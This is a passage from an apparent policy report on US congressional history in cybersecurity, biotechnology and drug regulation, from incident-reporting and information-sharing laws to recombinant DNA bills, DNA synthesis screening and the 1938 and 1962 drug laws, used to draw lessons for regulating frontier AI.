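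The commission also wanted each chamber to create a select committee on cybersecurity, modeled on the intelligence committees, with power over legislation and budgets as well as oversight. Neither chamber did so, probably because the existing chairs would have lost jurisdiction and the commission needed their support for its other recommendations.

Experts disagreed about whether the idea was worth pursuing. Among those Handler interviewed, Ronald Marks, a former intelligence and Capitol Hill official, thought it "unlikely to happen" and suggested giving the budget committees a special role in cybersecurity instead. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a research institute, also doubted that Congress would ever create umbrella committees but thought it could reduce the number of committees claiming jurisdiction. Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University blamed a lack of political will and said the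 existing committees could do the job. CNAS was skeptical because cybersecurity affects defense, finance, farming and health, and a single committee would still leave other committees in charge of much of the relevant law. The same objection applies to proposals for a single AI committee.

### Incident reporting in 2022

In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. The hackers, whom US officials linked to Russian intelligence, got into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye chose to disclose the attack publicly, though no general law required it to tell even the government. Members of Congress had to consider what would have happened if FireEye had kept quiet.

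In May 2021, criminals broke into the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers in the Southeast emptied filling stations. CISA's acting director told senators that the agency had learned of the attack from the FBI rather than from Colonial.

Regulators acted first, under existing powers. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which has authority over pipelines as well as airports, ordered operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. Two Senate committees wrote competing bills for all critical infrastructure. Leaders of the Intelligence Committee proposed a 24-hour reporting deadline and heavy daily fines. Gary Peters and Rob Portman, who led Homeland Security, proposed 72 hours and no such fines. The two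 sides agreed on a joint text by November, mostly following the Homeland Security proposal, but negotiators left it out of that year's defense authorization after a late dispute among Senate Republicans over its scope.

On March 1, 2022, five days after Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, the Senate passed the text by unanimous consent as part of a larger cybersecurity package. The Justice Department complained that companies would report to CISA and not directly to the FBI, but supporters kept the text largely as it was. Leaders moved the reporting provisions into a government funding bill, which became law on March 15. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the law to the two earlier attacks, and the urgency to fears of cyberattacks linked to the war.

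The law was signed ten months after the Colonial attack, which is quick for Congress, and it did impose a duty on private companies. It helped that millions of drivers had already felt the harm and that the duty was cheap compared with the security standards of 2012. The law also gave companies a protection in return, since regulators may not use a report as the sole basis for enforcement against the company that filed it. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court, but cannot impose a fine itself.

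The duty has still not taken effect. The law left CISA to define which companies it covered and what counted as a serious incident. The agency's April 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organizations, and many of them asked for a narrower rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, and a Homeland Security shutdown caused further delay. It sent a final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, as of November 10, the review was still pending and only civilian federal agencies had to report to CISA. Once the rule applies, covered companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

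Some of the delay comes from divided authority. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 existing federal incident-reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. Companies do not want another that asks for the same facts in a different form. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers first need to tie each requirement to a public purpose. Agencies that want reports for different purposes, such as warning other targets or protecting investors, have reason to ask different questions.

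### How the 2015 law lapsed

The information-sharing law expired on September 30, 2025, as the government shut down, despite broad support for renewing it. Industry wanted renewal, the White House asked for ten more years, and members of both parties in both chambers agreed. The House Homeland Security Committee had voted unanimously that year to renew the law through 2035.

The main obstacle was Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs Senate Homeland Security. He wants any long-term renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the work that CISA, the agency, did on disinformation under President Biden. Peters, now the senior Democrat on the committee, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul canceled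 a markup expected to include a renewal, and that talks between the two senators on his amendment made no progress.

Congress has since kept the law alive through funding bills. The measure that ended the shutdown revived it on November 12, 2025, but only through January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed a spending act on February 3 (Orrick, 2026). That act extended the law through September and applied retroactively to cover the earlier gap. A third stopgap moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

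Overlapping jurisdiction gave supporters other routes, as Baumgartner and Jones would predict. In July 2025, Senate Intelligence, which had written the original bill, put a ten-year extension of CISA 2015 into its annual authorization (Friedman 2025, *Senate Intelligence reauthorization bill features 10-year CISA 2015 extension*). In 2026 the House included one in its defense authorization. The Senate version left it out, and on November 1, 35 business groups wrote to the Armed Services leaders asking them to restore it, citing AI systems that find and exploit software flaws. But Paul had objected to earlier attempts to use the defense bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The bill's negotiators tend to leave out provisions that the chair with jurisdiction opposes, so a must-pass bill does not always get around a committee.

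Senate leaders could have overridden Paul by bringing a renewal to the floor, where they very likely had the 60 votes needed. That would have taken days of floor time, while a short extension in a funding bill needed no extra time. The lapses also did limited visible damage. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," though uncertainty may have kept new organizations from joining. Companies may have expected Congress to cover the gap retroactively, as it did.

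Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so Paul will lose the chair. Peters is retiring, and Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, cosponsored his ten-year extension. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal that gives Congress time to update the law for AI, for example by covering "distillation attacks," in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs.

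### Whether the pieces add up to a comprehensive law

Congress has spread some elements of a comprehensive law, such as a named agency and a reporting duty, across several statutes.

| Measure | What it does | Duty on private companies | How it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act of 2012 | Security standards for critical infrastructure | Mandatory at first, later mostly voluntary | Failed twice in the Senate |
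| Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Legal protection for sharing threat information | None | Government funding bill |
| CISA Act of 2018 | Created the agency | None | On its own |
| Defense authorization for fiscal 2021 | National Cyber Director, stronger CISA | Few | Defense bill, over a veto |
| Incident-reporting law of 2022 | Reports of attacks and ransom payments | Reporting, once the rule takes effect | Government funding bill |

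Even together, these statutes are not a comprehensive law. CISA coordinates and advises, but it has little power to tell a private company how to protect itself. Different agencies enforce specific rules for some industries, including health care and finance. For most other companies, CNAS notes, the Federal Trade Commission relies on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Every state has a law on notifying people whose data hackers have stolen, but Congress has never passed a national one.

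One argument for this arrangement is that a bank and a water utility face different threats, so the regulators who know each industry should set its rules. Heather West, formerly of Mozilla, told Handler that a hybrid would work best, with each committee handling its own part and Congress passing broader bills where needed. That works where a capable regulator already exists, but elsewhere there may be nobody with the power to act. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, under a drinking-water law that does not mention cybersecurity. Three states sued, joined by water industry groups, and the agency withdrew the policy that October after a federal appeals court put it on hold. The 2012 bill would have covered water systems, among other infrastructure.

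## Biotechnology: failed bills in the 1970s, narrow laws later

Supporters of the 2012 cybersecurity bill warned of a disaster that had not happened, and the bill failed. Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a closer precedent for catastrophic AI risk because the scientists themselves warned the public that their experiments might create dangerous new germs. Members of Congress responded with at least a dozen bills, and none became law. Congress later passed several narrow laws on biotechnology, mostly after a frightening event or under pressure from a state law.

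### The moratorium, Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object because he feared that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment.

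By 1973 easier methods allowed many laboratories to run such experiments. In 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues called for a worldwide moratorium on some of them until scientists could assess the risks. Researchers complied, though no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, warned against regulating risks that nobody could quantify.

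Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the health subcommittee, complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private." His bill to create a study commission passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on June 23, 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms with airlocks. Scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH grants. Other federal research agencies soon adopted the same rules, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them.

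### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Cities and states began to consider their own rules. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on banning the research at Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The council later let the work continue under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. Maryland, New York, and six cities and towns eventually passed measures, by Spivak and colleagues' count. University administrators lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, much as AI companies do now.

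Kennedy and Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, had asked President Ford in July 1976 to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. An interagency committee concluded that this would require a new statute and listed what it should contain. The Carter administration turned the list into a bill, S. 1217, which Kennedy introduced on April 1, 1977. Kennedy then rewrote the bill to give authority to an independent commission similar to the agency that regulated nuclear power.

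In the House, Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, chaired the Commerce subcommittee on health and wrote a rival bill, H.R. 7897, that kept the health department in charge. The House Science Committee also held 12 days of hearings on the subject in 1977, and a Senate Commerce subcommittee under Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, held hearings in November. The four committees involved had produced two incompatible proposals for who should regulate.

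Scientists began to lobby once they saw the details of the bills. Some threatened researchers with prison, and one set fines of up to $50,000. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages, and most of them stopped ignoring Congress, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

Their argument grew stronger as evidence accumulated that the risk was lower than they had feared. The guidelines had been drafted with too little advice from experts on infectious disease, who thought it improbable that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* commonly used in laboratories, could become an epidemic germ. A workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence in June 1977. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 scientists signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill that same month at the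 Gordon Conference, an annual meeting whose 1973 session had helped start the alarm. Kennedy put off action in September.

The House bill also stalled for other reasons. Xconomy partly blames animosity between Rogers and Harley Staggers, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the full Commerce Committee. In a memo, Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the subcommittee, instead blames a "deluge" of amendments on minor procedures, along with scientists' poor understanding of administrative law. Both accounts describe conflict within a single committee, so giving the subject to one committee would not have prevented it.

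Early in 1978 Staggers and Rogers agreed to cosponsor a simpler bill. According to Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, it would have applied the guidelines' safety rules to everyone for two years, with inspections and fines of $5,000, while a commission studied what to do next. Fredrickson endorsed it as "the most promising solution yet proposed." Staff from the House, the Senate and the administration had discussed the approach beforehand, so the bill overcame much of the earlier rivalry.

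The bill failed too. The main remaining dispute was over preemption. The bill would have let a state or city set stricter rules only if they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Universities wanted tighter limits on local rules, while environmental groups wanted no limits. In June 1978 The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Senate aides thought no bill could pass without some federal override. Kennedy opposed full federal control and was rumored to be losing interest.

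By then Congress had little reason to force a compromise. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, approved looser guidelines, put more members of the public on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, and asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers over private laboratories. Companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly later submitted their plans to the committee voluntarily. The fading sense of danger is the most persuasive explanation for the failure, because it also accounts for the 1978 bill, which failed even though the chairs cooperated and the head of NIH supported it.

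### Whether the outcome vindicates the bills' opponents

Opponents of the bills can say that the feared accidents never came. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. Many of the scientists who raised the alarm decided within about three years that they had overstated the danger. NIH relaxed its rules quickly in the early 1980s, and a licensing commission with criminal penalties would probably have been slower to give up its powers.

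Even the guidelines were hard to change because they included no procedure for revision. Fredrickson recalls that they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced. Critics added to the delay by suing under a 1969 law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions. In one suit, they tried to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk in dispute.

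Supporters of regulation can answer that the research went ahead under safety rules, so its record cannot show what would have happened without them. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that their caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. On this view, learning that the danger was small justified the precautions.

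The comparison with AI is weaker on two points. NIH could do without a statute because federal agencies paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money, whereas private companies pay for frontier AI models, so no agency has similar leverage over them. Biologists also tested their fears in the laboratory and found them exaggerated, while AI models have become better at some of the things people worried about, such as exploiting software flaws.

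The main bills failed even though leading scientists had warned Congress about their own work and Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency at the time. Unlike supporters of stricter drug laws after thalidomide, Kennedy and Rogers had no injured people to point to.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

The question returned when scientists wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a field trial of bacteria altered to reduce frost damage to crops. Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against genetic engineering since the 1970s, sued. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Companies needed to know which agency could approve a product and which laws applied.

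In June 1986 the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a policy statement that required no vote in Congress. Its premise was that engineered products posed the same kinds of risk as other products, so agencies could regulate them under existing laws. The FDA would handle food and drugs, the Agriculture Department would handle plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would handle pesticides and new industrial microbes.

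This arrangement matched the way Congress divides work among its committees. The Agriculture committees oversee the Agriculture Department and the pesticide law, while House Energy and Commerce oversees the FDA and the law on toxic chemicals. A later bill to create a single biotechnology regulator would have had to take work from agencies that each had a committee to defend them. Sponsors also had to show that existing law left a gap, which administrations of both parties repeatedly denied.

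Later bills therefore tended to target one agency. In 2002, Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a bill requiring companies to get FDA approval before selling a genetically engineered food, but it never passed. The FDA had decided in 1992 that most such foods needed no special approval, and it relied on companies to consult it voluntarily.

Using old laws sometimes produced odd results. The FDA regulated a fast-growing engineered salmon by treating its added DNA as a veterinary drug, and took about 20 years to approve the fish. But the framework gave companies a regulator without a new law from Congress, and Americans have eaten engineered crops since the 1990s with no established harm to health. The House AI task force and the White House's 2026 framework both recommended the same approach for AI, although frontier models have no existing regulator.

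### The laws that did pass

| Law | What it restricts | Trigger | How it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiterrorism act (1996) | Transfers of dangerous pathogens | Plague bacteria sent by mail; Oklahoma City bombing | Part of a terrorism bill |
| Bioterrorism Act (2002) | Possession, use and transfer of those pathogens | Anthrax letters | On its own |
| Smallpox provision (2004) | Making or acquiring the smallpox virus | No attack; warnings about terrorism | Part of an intelligence bill |
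| Embryo-editing rider (2015) | FDA review of edited human embryos | First reported editing of human embryos | Annual spending bill |
| Food disclosure law (2016) | State labeling rules; requires disclosure nationally | Vermont's labeling law | On its own |
| BIOSECURE Act (2025) | Federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology suppliers | Rivalry with China | Defense authorization |

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a Maryland supplier on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist, and the supplier mailed them. Prosecutors could charge Harris only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. The Oklahoma City bombing had killed 168 people a month earlier, and Congress was already writing a terrorism bill. Lawmakers added a section that required the health department to list dangerous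 pathogens and regulate their transfer. President Clinton signed the bill in April 1996.

Laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received the listed pathogens, so the government still did not know everyone who held them. That gap became obvious in the fall of 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. Two of the letters were addressed to senators, and one Senate office building closed for three months.

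The Bioterrorism Act became law in June 2002, about eight months after the first death in the 2001 anthrax attacks. It required laboratories to register even if they only possessed a listed pathogen, and it made unregistered possession a crime. It also required the Justice Department to check the background of anyone with access. The House approved the final text 425 to 1 and the Senate 98 to 0. Kennedy, who had failed to pass a law in 1977, helped write the Senate bill as chair of the health committee.

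The act divided the work among three departments and also covered food imports and drinking water. Many committees had a claim to such a broad subject, but none of them held the law up for long, because delay was hard to defend after an attack had reached senators' own offices. It is less clear whether the law would have prevented the attack, since the FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist whose job had involved working with anthrax for years.

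Congress sometimes acted on a warning alone. In 2004 it made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, although building the virus from synthetic DNA was then very difficult. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes problems with the law, which covered any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, arguably including the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that they could commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006.

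The embryo rider also came before any known harm. Chinese researchers reported editing human embryos in April 2015, and by December Congress had barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has kept renewing the ban in spending bills, although it never passed a ban on human reproductive cloning. The smallpox provision and the rider were short additions to much larger bills, and few organized interests stood to lose from them. Kennedy's commission, by contrast, would have licensed laboratories at most major universities.

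The 2016 law concerned labeling, not safety. Vermont had required labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. The House voted in 2015 to block such state laws and leave labeling voluntary, but Senate Democrats stopped a similar bill in March 2016. In late June, the Senate Agriculture Committee's chair, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and its senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, agreed on a bill that required companies to disclose engineered ingredients nationwide but let them do so with a code that shoppers scan. President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

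Vermont's labeling law therefore led Congress to pass a federal law, which two dozen state privacy laws have not done. National food companies cannot easily print separate packages for Vermont, and several had begun changing labels across the country. Democrats gained a weak federal requirement, and industry gained preemption while conceding little. A state frontier AI law could create similar pressure if it imposed an expensive duty that developers could not confine to that state. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cost developers much less to follow.

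### The biotechnology commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defense authorization for fiscal 2022. Like the Solarium Commission, it includes sitting lawmakers and has gotten proposals into law through the defense authorization. Its chair is Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped run the AI forums of 2023. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) reports that Congress put a group of the commission's proposals for the Pentagon into the authorization for fiscal 2025.

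The next year's defense bill included the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies and their grant and loan recipients from using equipment or services from certain foreign companies, mainly Chinese. The House passed an earlier version as a separate bill in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reports that the House approved the combined bill by 312 to 112.

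The commission's main report, in April 2025, called for spending at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The report also addressed the screening of synthetic DNA. Congress has been more willing to adopt the commission's proposals on defense and competition with China than to impose new obligations on American DNA suppliers. The commission's authority ends on December 31, 2026.

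### Bills on screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Leading suppliers agreed in 2009 to check their customers and the sequences they ordered, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. An interagency group had preferred guidance to a law because officials could update it easily and would not need a new regulator. Fredrickson had made the same argument for guidelines in 1976.

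AI has made DNA screening more urgent, since a model that helps design a pathogen is less dangerous if nobody will make the pathogen's DNA. In 2024 the Biden administration told recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stronger replacement within 90 days, but the White House did not issue one until November 5, 2026. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that grantees must buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more DNA units with tested software. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

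The policy still does not cover anyone who does not take federal money, the same gap that Kennedy and Javits wanted to close in 1976. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Only a statute can reliably cover those laboratories and their suppliers.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis suppliers selling to US customers to screen orders. It went only to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge the two.

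Unlike the biologists of 1977, the DNA synthesis industry wants a law. Major suppliers already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that don't. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies would bear little of the cost, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they would accept a law on their own models.

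Mehta and Hopkins (2026) argue in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a policy window has opened. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. But the count includes letters, reports and a press release, so it measures attention better than progress toward a law. They also warn that partisan and jurisdictional conflicts could stop even a bipartisan bill. In April 2026, a related bill from Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd on the risks of engineering biology went to the Senate Homeland Security committee, giving a second committee an interest in the subject.

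NTI hopes for a law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The November policy could help by giving Congress tested standards to write into a statute. It could also reduce the urgency, as the revised NIH guidelines did in 1978, because members may conclude that the executive branch has already dealt with most of the problem.

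## Drug safety: laws that followed the poisonings of 1937 and thalidomide

Drug regulation shows what can happen when the feared accident occurs. Congress rewrote federal drug law in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans. It did so again in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. The comprehensive 1938 act, as amended, is still the basis of drug regulation. But both times a bill had been before Congress for over a year when the disaster became news, and the disaster explains only part of what passed.

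### The bill of 1933

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government seize mislabeled or adulterated medicines only once they were on sale, and it did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. To stop a false claim on a label, prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to deceive. A jury acquitted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that diabetics took instead of insulin.

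In early 1933 Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, whose department then included the FDA. According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), they began with the limits on insecticide residue on fruit and moved on to the other failings of the 1906 act. Tugwell got President Roosevelt's permission to replace it. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, recounts the campaign in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The drafters kept the FDA as an agency that policed violations after they happened. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system.

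The chairs of both Agriculture committees said they could not take up the bill. Tugwell's group turned to Royal Copeland, a New York Democrat and physician on the Senate Commerce Committee. He introduced the bill on June 12, 1933, without having read all of it.

Medicine makers and apple growers objected to the bill, as did publishers who feared losing advertising. Newspapers mostly ignored it. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page only once in five years, and that was because of a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Women's organizations did most of the lobbying for it. The FDA, which could not legally spend money to influence Congress, put together an exhibit of harmful products that became known as the "Chamber of Horrors." The Senate passed a weakened bill in May 1935, after voting 44 to 29 to restrict the FDA's power to seize a mislabeled product in many places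 at once.

### The fight over advertising

Copeland's bill would also have let the FDA regulate advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. The FTC already had power over false advertising of all goods, though at first it could only order an advertiser to stop. In 1934 Ewin Davis, an FTC commissioner and former Tennessee congressman, offered the Senate committee amendments that would have sent advertising cases to the commission.

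Patent medicine makers preferred the FTC, presumably because it was the milder regulator. Many larger advertisers and publishers came to favor the FDA as the bill softened, and Cavers suspects that the dispute might have faded if the FTC had not fought so hard for its jurisdiction. The House Interstate and Foreign Commerce Committee, the forerunner of today's Energy and Commerce Committee, sided with the FTC. In June 1936 the House passed a version that left the regulation of all advertising to the commission.

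House and Senate negotiators settled most other points but deadlocked over whether the FDA or the FTC should regulate advertising. Copeland proposed giving the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health, and the Senate agreed. On June 20 the House rejected the compromise by 190 to 70. Sam Rayburn, a Texas Democrat who supported the compromise, said that in 23 years nobody had lobbied the Capitol harder on a bill than the members of the FTC. An opponent asked whether the House wanted to hand enforcement to Tugwell or leave it with Davis and other former congressmen on the commission.

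The food and drug bill died in that Congress. This case supports the turf explanation more strongly than any earlier one, because both chambers had passed the bill and the main remaining question was which agency would enforce part of it. But the dispute was also about substance, since choosing the FTC meant choosing weaker penalties.

Clarence Lea, the California Democrat who chaired the House committee in the next Congress, ended the dispute by moving advertising into a different bill. The Senate had passed a measure from Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat, to strengthen the FTC generally, and Lea's committee added provisions on food, drug and cosmetic advertising. The House passed the amended bill on January 12, 1938. The Senate accepted the final text on March 14, after Copeland admitted that the House would never give the FDA power over advertising. Roosevelt signed the Wheeler-Lea Act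 a week later.

Cavers considered the act a defeat for consumers because an advertiser would usually face only an order to stop, unless the product was dangerous or the government could prove fraud. But the act settled the dispute that had killed the 1936 bill. Lea's side had begun this maneuver before the session ended in August 1937, so it was not a response to the poisonings that autumn.

### What the sulfanilamide deaths added

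In the fall of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), a Congressional Research Service report. Other counts are slightly lower.

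FDA inspectors recovered almost all of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. Their only legal ground was the product's name, Elixir Sulfanilamide. An elixir has to contain alcohol, and this one did not, so the label was false. If the company had called it a solution, the agency would have had no power to seize it.

None of the earlier versions of Copeland's bill would clearly have prevented the deaths. They would have given the FDA better grounds to seize the product, but only after people had started taking it. Late in 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill to stop companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe, and the Senate passed it without debate. Virgil Chapman, a Kentucky Democrat, wrote a fuller version in the House, which Lea's committee added to the main bill in the spring of 1938. A manufacturer would have to send the FDA its safety tests and could begin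 selling the drug unless the agency objected within a set period. Congress had accepted something close to licensing for new drugs, which the drafters had avoided five years earlier.

Other opponents kept fighting the bill after the deaths. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide residue, and the House committee added a provision that would have let a single district court suspend a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, said keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting this provision. The House passed the bill with the provision intact on June 1, 1938, about eight months after the poisonings. Negotiators softened the provision, and the House gave final approval on June 13, three days before Congress adjourned. Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, eight days after Copeland died.

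*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) notes that scholars commonly explain new regulation as the result of a tragedy that stirs the public and forces politicians to act. That explanation only partly fits the 1938 law. Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass, and that the struggle was over how strong it would be. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an FDA magazine article, says that the parties had resolved most of their arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the final vote. The deaths explain why the law required safety review of new drugs, and perhaps why it passed when it did. Its rules on cosmetics, labels and food standards owe more to the five-year campaign for the law.

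### Kefauver's bill on drug prices

The next major change began as an antitrust investigation. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, which opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. In one typical finding, described in *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), Upjohn charged 14 cents for a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make, because a dose of insulin cost about 14 cents.

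In April 1961, after 17 months of hearings, Kefauver introduced S. 1552. The bill would have required companies to license their drug patents to competitors after three years for a fixed fee of 8%, and to show that a variation on an existing drug worked better before they could patent it. It would also have required accurate advertising, simple generic names and proof that new drugs were effective. Kefauver wrote it as an amendment to the antitrust laws, which sent it to his own committee. Howard Coble's allies made the same drafting choice for the database bill in 1999.

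Winton Rankin, then an assistant commissioner at the FDA, recalled in the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Winton Rankin* (1974) that the agency expected no law from Kefauver because the senator was outside the committees that normally handled food and drugs. Kefauver had asked the FDA for proposals and used some of them, but officials thought they were humoring him. The White House was busy with Medicare and school funding. Wilbur Cohen, who was in charge of the health department's legislation, called the bill's patent question "problem number 37" in a companion interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974).

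The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practicing doctors could judge whether a drug worked. Drug companies called the bill an attack on free enterprise. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, and Wilkening thinks the senator lost President Kennedy's support as a result.

The administration eventually prepared a milder bill. Oren Harris, an Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House Commerce committee, held hearings on it from June 19 to 22, 1962, where, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a drug industry representative warned that letting the FDA settle disputes over effectiveness would resemble a "totalitarian system." That June, Judiciary Committee aides, department officials and industry lawyers rewrote S. 1552 at a private meeting without Kefauver, who denounced the result on the Senate floor.

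### Thalidomide and the law of October 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its maker withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. In 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 act, a drug was cleared automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete.

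Kelsey's refusals kept thalidomide off the US market, but the company had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. An FDA survey that Lehnhard cites found that 3,879 women of childbearing age had received the drug and that nine of them had given birth to a malformed child.

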